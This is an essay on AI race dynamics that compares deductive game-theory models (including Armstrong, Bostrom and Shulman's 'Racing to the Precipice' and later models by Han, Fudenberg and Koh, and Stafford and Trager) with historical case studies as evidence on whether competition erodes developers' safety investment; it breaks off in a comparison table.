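# Abstract Models and Historical Case Studies as Evidence about Competition between AI Developers

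## The question and the terms it needs

A common claim is that closer competition makes developers of artificial intelligence (AI) less careful. Here, "developers" means the companies at the "frontier", those with the most capable general-purpose models. According to Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, the leading American ones in late 2026 are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, often only a few months apart, and Anthropic puts its own lead over the large Chinese developers at six to twelve months. The question is timely because the heads of all four American companies publicly agreed in September 2026 that the race should slow, while International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* listed new products from three of the four in early October.

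Some of the people who make the claim run AI companies. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom and so make the risks of AI more acute. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that a very capable system is faster and easier to build without regard for its safety, so rivals who prize being first will take time and money away from safety research.

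A modeller would defend the claim roughly as follows. Two developers each divide a fixed stock of effort between capability and safety, and whoever finishes first wins a prize that the other loses. A developer with a long lead can put a lot of effort into safety and still finish first, and its distant rival gains little by skimping on safety. When the two are level, a small shift of effort from safety to capability can decide who wins. Both therefore make the shift, and the winning system is less safe than it would have been under a wide lead. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known argument of this kind in 2016; *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) credits them with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken safety incentives. The argument doesn't rely on any company's records, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject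 an assumption or find an error in the logic.

A historian would start with actual events. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the limitations of the 737 Max, and people died. As a contrary example, the article cites the Asilomar conference of 1975, which did much to keep research on new DNA technologies from outrunning the understanding of its risks. It explains the difference by saying that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. These two examples are only the start of a historical argument. To use Boeing as evidence, a historian would have to show from the company's records that managers hid the limitations because of competition with Airbus and would not have done so otherwise. Boeing was also the firm trying to catch up, so the episode supports a claim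 about firms that are behind at least as well as one about close races.

### Models, cases, races and trade-offs

A *deductive model* is a simplified, usually mathematical, description of actors and their payoffs (numbers that stand for how much an actor values each outcome), from which the modeller derives conclusions by logic. The conclusions hold wherever the assumptions hold, and changing the assumptions can reverse them. In *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe (2018) singled out the proposition that races are more dangerous the smaller the leader's margin. He called it plausible and important but asked whether it was robust, citing a 2004 model by the economist Johannes Hörner in which the race is most intense when the racers are far apart. Although intensity is not the same as danger, the argument that close races are more dangerous depends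 on their being more intense, so Hörner's result is a real difficulty for it.

A *historical case study* examines one past episode in detail to support or test a general claim. Its inputs are documents, testimony, and the researcher's choice of episode.

A *race* is a competition in which arriving first, or being ahead, brings a reward that rivals then lose in whole or part. Dafoe also defines a race by large gains from relative advantage. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) object that AI has no finish line and that a lead in it does not last. The definition used here doesn't require a finish line, since it includes rewards for being ahead. But the objection does cast doubt on the size of the reward. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods, yet the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival, R1,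 four months later. A four-month lead is worth less than a permanent one, so it gives developers less reason to cut corners. Arbel and Tokson nonetheless think that treating AI as a race undermines safety, because people who believe they are in a race act accordingly.

A *speed-safety trade-off* exists where making a technology safer delays it, or developing it faster makes it less safe. Nobody knows how steep this trade-off is for advanced AI. Dafoe sets out views that put the cost of safety at 1–10 per cent of the cost of developing a system, at 10–100 per cent, or at well over the whole cost. Present-day developers do report some trade-off. Anthropic told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted in the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. UA.News' *A six-week pause and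 a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the company delayed pretraining its next flagship model, the most expensive stage of building it, by at least six weeks to strengthen safeguards.

The claim about careless developers depends on both a race and a trade-off between safety and speed. If safety took no time, rivals could work as fast as possible and still be careful. Without a reward for being ahead, safety would still cause delay, but no developer would lose anything to a rival by accepting it.

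### Equilibrium, in one table

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central concept is *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no actor would gain by changing only its own. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep up their safety work or cut it. The payoffs below are invented, and each cell lists A's first and B's second.

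| | B keeps safety work | B cuts safety work |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps safety work** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A cuts safety work** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps its safety work, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 0 by keeping and 1 by cutting. Cutting is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both cut, and each gets 1. Both would prefer the top-left cell, where each gets 3, but that cell is not an equilibrium, because either developer could gain a point by cutting. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

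The two 4s could instead be 2s if a developer that cuts safety work alone wins the market but also creates a *shared hazard*, a risk from one actor's choices that harms all the actors, itself included. If B keeps its safety work, A now gets 3 by keeping its own and only 2 by cutting it, so keeping it is A's best reply. If B cuts, A still does better by cutting, getting 1 rather than 0. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both developers keep their safety work and one in which both cut it. This is a *stag hunt*, named after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, though either can catch a hare alone.

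What A does in a stag hunt depends on what it expects of B. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B keeping up its safety work. Keeping up its own safety work then gives A an expected payoff of 3*p*, and cutting it gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Keeping is better when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping gives 3*p* and cutting gives 3*p* + 1, so cutting is better by one point at every value of *p*, and reassuring A about B doesn't change its choice. If the payoff in the stag hunt for keeping up safety work while the other developer cuts it is −1 instead of 0, *p* must be above two thirds for keeping to be better. Economists use the term *comparative statics* for working out how a model's result changes when one assumption or parameter changes.

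Published models are more complex, but their outcomes depend on the same factor. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed from moment to moment under a shared risk of disaster. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the kind they mainly study. In a middle range, racing and *pacing* (deliberately slowing capability development so that safety work can keep up) are both equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is the only one.

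A payoff table for one round can also mislead about a contest that lasts many. In the race game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) adopts from Fernández Domingos and Han, the unsafe choice has the higher payoff in every round, whatever the other company does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average, and each unsafe choice adds to a company's own risk of losing everything it has earned when the race ends. Whether unsafe choices earn a company more over the whole race therefore depends on the size of that risk, which the payoffs for one round leave out. Researchers dispute which game AI developers are in. One preprint, summarised in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, distinguishes four games.

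### Four kinds of claim

"Competition makes developers careless" can mean that competition could have this effect, that it is having it now, that the effect is a particular size, or that some policy would weaken it. People confuse these claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

*Possibility* is the easiest to establish. One consistent model or one well-documented episode is enough. The table above shows that two developers can both cut safety even though both want it. One position that Dafoe lists is that companies already have the right incentives, because nobody wants to build a bridge that falls down. Anyone who takes this as a general truth has to say which of the table's numbers could never occur.

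Showing that the mechanism is *operating now* requires evidence from today's developers, which neither a model with invented payoffs nor a case study of a 2010s aircraft can provide. The available evidence is mixed. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reported that Jon Benton, an Anthropic employee, quit in 2026 and accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety". The six-week delay is evidence in the other direction, although Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but also describes an opposing force. Recruits tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. If both forces are at work, a single careless or careful act is weak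 evidence of which is stronger.

The size of the effect is therefore a separate question. Answering it requires measurement or *calibration*, which means choosing a model's numbers so that the model reproduces given facts or assumed targets. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* is unusually explicit about this distinction. It treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and presents its contribution as a breakdown of the effect and an estimate of its size. Such an estimate can be no more reliable than the facts and targets used to produce it.

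A claim about *policy* also predicts how people would respond to a rule that does not yet exist. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not closely follow the Americans. On those figures, following American progress roughly halves the gap, so a delay in American releases would slow Chinese developers too, contrary to the common worry that they would carry on at the same rate and overtake. Someone could thus be right that rivalry erodes safety, and right about how much, and still misjudge what a slowdown would do. A policy may also work for reasons unrelated to the mechanism its supporters cite.

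### Where AI governance research puts the two methods

Researchers who study how societies might steer AI already treat models and history separately. Maas's literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, has one heading for lessons from models and wargames and another for lessons from history. It describes both kinds of lessons as indirect, in contrast to work that tries to establish facts about AI development itself. It lists half a dozen lines of work on models, including strategy in risky technology races, competition under different safety-performance trade-offs, and the effect of computing prices on what developers spend on safety. The historical list is far longer, ranging from the treasure fleets of Ming China to the "missile gap" of 1957–1962, when the United States built up its long-range missiles because of a possibly mistaken view of what its rival was doing.

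The review's length is a poor guide to its relevance here. It sorts its historical material by how technologies developed and spread, how they affected societies, how societies reacted, and which attempts at governance worked. It has no heading for whether rivals cut back on safety as the gap between them closed, so a reader who wants cases on that question has to find them in episodes that other scholars studied for other purposes.

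Dafoe's 2018 list of methods for studying the politics of AI includes mathematical and informal theory, contemporary and historical case studies, close study of the relevant actors, statistics and scenario planning. On races in particular, he asked for new models and historical precedents, and for the ways in which each precedent fails as an analogy. A choice between models and history leaves out contemporary case studies. These are the most direct evidence on whether competition is eroding safety now, though also the hardest to get while companies control what outsiders see.

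### Firms and states

"The AI race" can mean the competition between companies for customers, investors and staff, or the competition between governments, chiefly those of the United States and China, for military and economic power. An argument about companies does not automatically hold for governments. Fudenberg and Koh assume that players maximise profit and that a disaster harms them only by ending their profits. They remark in a footnote that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, and they are right to be tentative. A government can order the companies under its jurisdiction to slow down, but nobody can give that order to both the United States and China. Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law, which does not apply to agreements between states.

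The two rivalries also affect each other. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* starts from Amodei's claim that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. Arbel and Tokson argue that official talk of a race either puts real pressure on companies or gives them "a convenient alibi" for neglecting safety. They quote the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI systems whose aims do not quite match those of the people in charge. If a company shortens its testing in such a climate, outsiders cannot tell from its conduct whether it is responding to a domestic competitor or obliging a government that wants to beat China.

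## How a deductive race model reaches its conclusion

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical version of the argument that close races make developers careless. It is an eight-page report for the Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal published it in 2016. The main result follows from the assumptions using only school algebra, so a reader can see exactly what each assumption contributes.

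### The assumptions

Several teams compete to build the first AI, which will be very powerful. The model describes the contest as follows.

- Chance gives each team a *capability*, with every value between 0 and some maximum equally likely.
- Each team chooses a *safety level* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). It chooses once, at the same time as the others.
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety level. The highest score wins, and the winner builds its AI first.
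- The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster, so the probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety.
- A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 minus *enmity* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster.

Enmity measures how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. At 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capability is more abstract, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret it as how fast a team could go with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

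The model builds the speed-safety trade-off into the score, where a full unit of safety reduces progress by a full unit. The maximum capability determines how much this matters. A team can make up almost any deficit by dropping its precautions if capabilities range from 0 to 1, but rarely if they range from 0 to 10.

Teams in the model have a reason to work on safety even though it only slows them down. *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's book about advanced AI, explains that a team that ignores safety entirely is trying to take over a world that will be worth nothing. Such a team would often do better with a smaller chance of a more valuable prize.

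### From a lead to a safety level

In the model, two teams each know their own capability and the other's. The stronger team is the leader, the weaker team is the laggard, and the difference between their capabilities is the lead. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s*.

To finish first, the laggard has to make up the lead out of its own precautions, which means choosing a safety level just below *s* − lead. Its AI then works with about that probability, so its expected payoff is about *s* − lead. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − enmity) × *s*. Undercutting therefore pays when

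*s* − lead > (1 − enmity) × *s*,

which simplifies to *s* > lead ÷ enmity.

To stay in front, the leader must keep its safety at or below its lead divided by enmity. It has no reason to go lower, because its payoff rises with its safety as long as it wins. It also never wants to concede, because it can match the laggard's score while being safer than the laggard. The leader therefore sets its safety at its lead divided by enmity or at 1, whichever is smaller.

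With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. The laggard then expects a payoff of 0.2 from losing (half of 0.4). To win, it would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.2, which would gain it nothing. If the leader chose 0.5 instead, the laggard would expect 0.25 from losing and nearly 0.3 from winning, so it would undercut the leader. At enmity 1, losing is worth nothing to the laggard, so it will undercut whenever it can win with any safety at all. The leader must then lower its safety to 0.2, which raises the probability of disaster from 0.6 to 0.8.

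Armstrong and colleagues give this derivation in a few lines and pass over the existence of other equilibria. Lead ÷ enmity is only the highest safety the leader can sustain. At enmity 0.5, the laggard might drop all its precautions even though it will lose. The leader would then have to cut its safety to 0.2 to stay in front, and neither team could gain by changing its own choice. There are good grounds for setting this equilibrium aside, because the laggard's recklessness can never help it and would hurt it if the leader chose more safety. But the leader's safety in this equilibrium is 0.2 at either level of enmity, so the conclusion that enmity matters when capabilities are public depends on which equilibrium is chosen as well as on the listed assumptions.

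### Averaging over many races

The result so far applies to a single lead, so the model averages over all the leads that chance could produce to get an overall risk. When two capabilities are each drawn at random from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, the average lead is one third. At enmity 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so average safety is also one third and the risk of disaster is two thirds.

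At enmity 0.5, a lead of at least 0.5 is enough for complete safety, and a quarter of races have a lead that large. In the other three quarters, the average lead is about 0.22, and the leader's safety is twice its lead, so it averages about 0.44. Average safety across all races is 0.58, and the risk of disaster is 0.42. The general formula in the 2013 report gives the same two figures.

### What the teams know

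Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know less. With *private information*, each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With *no information*, teams don't even know their own. They thought the no-information case was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can test each other's released models, so they are probably somewhere between private and public information.

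In the no-information case, unlike the one above, teams cannot base their safety cuts on a known lead. Suppose two teams are both at full safety, with capabilities between 0 and 1, and one of them cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is better than losing by an amount equal to the enmity, so the team's expected payoff rises by 0.01 × enmity. The cut also adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of races that the team would have won anyway, which reduces its expected payoff by 0.005. At enmity 0.5 the gain and the reduction are equal, and both teams stay completely safe. At enmity 1 the gain is twice the reduction, and both teams cut their safety to 0.5, where winning is worth half as much and the two are equal again. For *n* teams, each team's safety is maximum capability ÷ (enmity × *n*), again with a ceiling of 1.

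When teams have private information, each team's safety level rises in proportion to its own capability. Two teams at enmity 1 each choose a safety level equal to half their capability, so a team with capability 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4. Weaker teams therefore take greater risks, but the strongest team always wins.

Putting a maximum capability of 1 into the report's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

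| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Five teams, enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Their own only | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

According to the report's abstract, danger surprisingly increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. The table supports this only in part. Complete ignorance is always safest, but at enmity 0.5, going from private to public information lowers the risk (from 0.56 to 0.42 for two teams). This exception appears in the body of the report but not in the abstract. At enmity 1, private and public information are equally dangerous in the table, and private information is safer only when capabilities vary more widely. With a maximum capability of 2, the risk for two teams is 0.33 with private information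 and 0.42 with public information.

The results differ because different teams take risks in each case. With private information, a winner is dangerous only if it is weak, and a weak team can win only if every other team is weak too. With public information, a winner can be dangerous if the top two teams are close in capability. As the range of capabilities widens, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Later modellers have revised the information result further. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) traces it to the assumptions that the team with the highest score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster.

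### Changing one number at a time

Much of such a model's usefulness comes from its comparative statics, which show how the risk changes when one parameter changes. A larger maximum capability lowers the risk in every version, because skimping on safety then gains a team relatively little. With two teams and public information, doubling the maximum from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 0.42 to 0.23 at enmity 0.5 and from 0.67 to 0.42 at enmity 1. When the maximum is close to zero, the outcome of the race depends almost entirely on the teams' precautions, and in equilibrium they take none. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that policy can change the maximum much, since the technology largely determines it.

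They see more room to influence enmity, through trust between groups, shared discoveries and joint projects. In their results, lowering enmity never raises the risk. But enmity is easy to misread, because it also depends on how bad a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents it as an advance of its own model of rival states that the harm from disaster can exceed the benefit of winning. The older model can express that too. Suppose a team values winning at 1, losing at 0 and disaster at −1. Rescaled so that disaster is 0 and winning is 1, losing is worth 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. If disaster is instead valued at −9, losing is worth 0.9 after rescaling, and enmity is only 0.1. Two teams with public information then run a disaster risk of about 0.10, which is still high for an outcome nine times as bad as victory is good. A bitter rivalry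 can therefore have low enmity in the model's sense if both sides fear disaster enough.

Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are unknown or public, as the table shows. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. At enmity 0.5 and a maximum capability of 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five, because the strongest of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble on safety. The model therefore supports the claim that more developers mean more danger only under certain assumptions about what the developers know about each other.

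### Relaxing the assumptions

Comparative statics vary the model's numbers but keep its structure. A harder test is to change the structure, starting with the rule that each unit of safety reduces progress by one unit. If it reduced progress by only half a unit, the laggard would have to sacrifice twice as much safety to make up the same lead, so the leader could be twice as safe. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 would allow the leader a safety level of 0.4, and the average risk would fall from 0.67 to 0.42, as if enmity had halved. If safety did not reduce progress at all, both teams would choose complete safety however close they were.

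Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, include this possibility in their own model through a parameter for how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The parameter can be low or even negative where the market rewards only safe products. For example, few people would buy a self-driving car that drove well but unsafely. In such markets, closely matched developers remain careful. They nevertheless think a substantial trade-off is more likely for AI. Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, was less sure. He thought that customers might favour ethical companies, and that safety and capability might reinforce each other in AI designed to work closely with people.

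Sharing the prize lowers the effective enmity between teams. At enmity 1, the winner gets everything. If the winner must instead give the loser a third of the prize, losing safely is worth half as much as winning safely, so the teams behave as they would at enmity 0.5. The leader with a lead of 0.2 then doubles its safety to 0.4. An equal split would remove any reason to undercut the other team on safety. Bova and colleagues use this effect to argue for a "windfall clause", under which developers would pledge part of any enormous profits to good causes.

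The model's omission of time matters more. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams reaching the equilibrium in small steps, each reducing its precautions in response to the others, but the equations don't include this process. A commenter in the online discussion *AI arms race* pointed out that a lab's spending on safety may rise a lot once its leaders believe that their current work is dangerous. Real rivals can also respond to each other, whereas in the one-shot game the laggard cuts its precautions and wins the race before the leader can react.

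Fudenberg and Koh describe the 2016 version as static. In their own model, firms can change speed at any moment. In its pacing equilibrium, the leading firm advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The threat that both will race later can also restrain them now, but both still race when the risk of disaster is low. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more tempting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the related worry that one side's decision to race makes its opponents more likely to race. A static model can't represent this effect, because everyone chooses only once and at the same time.

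Real competitors also have moves that the model leaves out. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a history of Soviet atomic spying, uses the model to judge how espionage between AI projects would affect risk. A commenter on it noted that a team that thought a rival was far ahead might consider starting a war, getting governments to restrict the rival, or depriving it of resources. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states would disable a rival's AI project rather than accept a large disadvantage. Such moves would undermine the model's most reassuring result, that a leader with a lead of 1 can be completely safe at any level of enmity. A lead that wide might provoke an attack, because at enmity 1 the laggard gets nothing, and sabotage that gave it even a small chance of winning safely would be worth trying if the drawbacks were small enough.

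The model also leaves out agreements between teams. In the earlier example, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader expects a payoff of 0.4 and the laggard 0.2. If both promised complete safety and kept the promise, the leader would still win, and their payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5. But the laggard could break its promise, cut its safety to just under 0.8 and win, with an expected payoff of almost 0.8, so the agreement would need inspection or some penalty to hold. At enmity 1 the laggard wouldn't gain from the agreement, so the leader would have to offer it something. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study an exchange of this kind, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries with it. They find that such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement.

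### A conditional claim and its direction

The derivation starts from the assumptions that precautions slow progress, that the team with the higher score always wins, and that teams prefer their own victory and choose their precautions once, without agreements or sabotage. It follows that a narrower lead never makes the winner safer and usually makes it less safe. In the chosen equilibrium, higher enmity between teams has the same effect.

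The mathematics cannot show whether AI developers meet the conditions, and nothing in the equations is specific to AI. Another participant in *AI arms race* observed that "AI" could just as well be an easy way to bioengineer anything, or a "super death ray of doom", and Armstrong and colleagues offer the model for other technology races. Evidence that AI fits the model has to come from outside it, from what developers actually give up to do safety work and what they expect to lose if a rival finishes first.

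The risks of 0.42 and 0.67 follow from the assumption that capabilities run from 0 to 1, so they are not estimates of real risks either. Nobody has measured the range of real developers' capabilities in units of safety forgone. More elaborate models have the same problem, though their numbers look more realistic. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that racing companies put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the strength of the contest between them so that they choose to do so. The contest accounts for 65 per cent of the added risk from racing if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is assumed to be 75 per cent, and for 44 per cent if that chance is assumed to be 25 per cent. The abstract of the journal version of the simpler model, *Racing to the precipice* (2016), rightly recommends the model as a guide to safer development only "should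 these results persist in more realistic models and analysis".

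## What later race models conclude and which assumptions decide it

Since 2016, several groups have built the kind of more realistic models that Armstrong and colleagues had in mind. These models change the assumptions about who suffers from a disaster, whether luck can overcome a lead, what rivals can see of each other, and whether a developer can slow down once the race has begun. Some of the older conclusions still hold and others reverse, usually because of one or two assumptions.

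### Teams that copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume that developers copy whoever is doing well, whereas in most race models developers work out their best choice. Teams race in pairs for a prize *B*. Some take precautions in every round and others in none. Precautions cost *c* a round, and a team that takes them needs *W* rounds to reach the prize. A team without them works *s* times as fast. Each round also brings in a smaller benefit *b*, which the two teams share in proportion to their speed. With probability *p*, a team that never takes precautions loses everything it has earned, while its rival keeps its own earnings. Now and then, a team tries another strategy at random instead of copying.

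*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified payoff matrix for this race. Each cell shows the row team's average payoff per round.

| | Rival takes precautions | Rival takes none |
|---|---|---|
| **Team takes precautions** | *B*/(2*W*) + *b*/2 − *c* | *b*/(*s* + 1) − *c* |
| **Team takes none** | (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sb*/(*s* + 1)) | (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/(2*W*) + *b*/2) |

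A careful team never wins the prize against a careless one, because the careless team always finishes first. Suppose *B* is 10,000, *W* is 100, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.6. A careful team then earns 51 against a careful rival and 0.6 against a careless one, while a careless team earns 61 and 31 against the same rivals. Carelessness spreads because a careless team earns more whatever its rival does, even though two careful teams earn more than two careless ones.

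When the prize is so large that the other terms barely matter, the outcome depends on two thresholds for *p*. Two careful teams do better than two careless ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. Carefulness spreads if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because it then earns a higher average payoff against an opponent who is equally likely to be careful or careless. With *s* at 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between them the "dilemma zone", because imitation makes every team careless there even though all would do better if all were careful. They call the range below 0.33 an "innovation zone" and treat carelessness there as good for society, but they measure welfare by the teams' own average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

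They also tried a team that starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move. Strategies like this often sustain cooperation in repeated games, but they don't help here because the team has already fallen behind by the time it reacts. Careful teams usually win when the prize is so distant that it matters less than the earnings in each round.

### Laggards that can win

In the 2016 model the laggard loses in equilibrium, so only the leader's caution matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the laggard a real chance of winning. Two rival states each have one of three levels of knowledge about a dangerous technology, and each can see the other's level. In every period a state may gain a level by luck, and it chooses whether to wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. At level 3 the technology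 is safe. A disaster harms both states equally, and both would rather lose the race than suffer one.

In one example, deploying at the limit of a state's knowledge carries an 11 per cent risk of disaster, and deploying one level below the limit carries a 1 per cent risk. A laggard at level 1 has no weaker version to deploy, so it takes the 11 per cent risk if it deploys. If it first caught up to level 2, it could deploy an equally powerful system at a 1 per cent risk. A close race can therefore be safer than an unequal one, provided that the laggard would otherwise have deployed at level 1.

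Enmity largely determines whether a state deploys early. If two states at level 2 both wait for level 3, each has an even chance of losing, so its expected loss is half the enmity (on a scale where a disaster is a loss of 1). Deploying the weaker version now avoids that loss if the attempt settles the race. Early deployment is therefore worthwhile if enmity, multiplied by the chance that the attempt settles the race, is more than twice the risk of disaster, or 0.02 in the example. Below that value nobody deploys early and there is no disaster. Somewhat above it, tied states accept the 1 per cent risk while a laggard still waits, so the close race is more dangerous. At higher values the laggard accepts its 11 per cent risk, and the unequal race is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues prove this pattern for certain ranges of the other parameters. They always pick the equilibrium with the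 least risk, so real states could do worse.

Their model implies that safety research can raise the overall risk of disaster by making the technology somewhat safer. At an enmity of 0.3, states deploy the most powerful version they have in every situation if its risk is below about 17 per cent, but above about 20 per cent they either wait or choose the weaker version.

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) applies the 2016 model's payoffs and single choice to two states but adds luck, so the state with the lower score can still win. A *decisiveness* parameter sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. At a decisiveness of 5, a lead of 0.2 gives a 73 per cent chance of winning, and at 20 it gives 98 per cent. The 2016 model is the limiting case, in which any lead guarantees a win.

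In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are level cut safety sharply to get ahead. Luck makes the race between level states less dangerous, because cutting safety then improves the odds of winning by less. Solving the equations for two exactly level states gives a safety level of 2 ÷ (decisiveness × enmity), with a ceiling of 1. At enmity 1, that is 0.4 when decisiveness is 5, 0.1 when it is 20, and zero in the 2016 limit. When states know only their own capability, the danger comes mainly from weak states that gamble, and it falls more slowly as luck plays a larger role. Public information is therefore safer than private information unless decisiveness is high. In an example with enmity at 0.9, private information becomes safer when decisiveness rises above about 6.

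### Firms that can stop

A state in those models can't reverse a decision to cut corners. Two models from 2026 let firms react to each other over time. In the simpler one, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance at the same speed until they stop permanently. Only advancing the technology creates a risk of disaster, so a firm that has stopped can keep earning from what it has built without adding to the risk. A disaster ends both firms' profits.

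If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where further progress would increase risk faster than it increases the profits of a firm whose rival has stopped. A firm that stops at that point knows that its rival will see it and stop too. A monopolist would stop at the same point or earlier. But if firms learn of a stop after a long enough delay, there are equilibria in which both race forever and disaster is certain.

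Firms may also doubt each other's rationality. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm would rather stop at once if the other did, but its rival might be a type that never stops. If the firms have little trust in each other's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With moderate trust, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

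In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, a pause is reversible and safety research advances at a fixed rate. The risk depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, even during a pause. Suppose profits grow by 10 per cent a year when both firms go at full speed, and safety research moves half as fast. If both firms keep pace with safety research, profits grow by 5 per cent a year. Both firms prefer this to both racing once the risk from racing is equivalent to more than about a 5 per cent chance per year of losing everything.

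That shared preference doesn't end the race by itself, because a firm that pauses while its rival continues gives up profit without making anyone safer. This helps explain why racing and pacing are both equilibria in the middle of the three regions described earlier. When one firm has a lead, its progress alone sets the risk. If the hazard is high enough, the leader would rather wait for its rival to catch up, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, but racing is still possible even when safety research is almost as fast as capability research.

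### Crowded markets

Two further models from 2026 concern the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across the board. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety lowers the risk of doom. In the model, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number, but above that number they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of doom when AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number.

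Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three labs during a "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses once what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A fixed 5 per cent goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the stakes of all three.

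### Where the answers differ

| Model | Do more developers raise risk? | Does knowing rivals' capabilities raise risk? | Can restraint hold without enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Yes | Not modelled | Yes, if carelessness is dangerous enough or the prize is distant |
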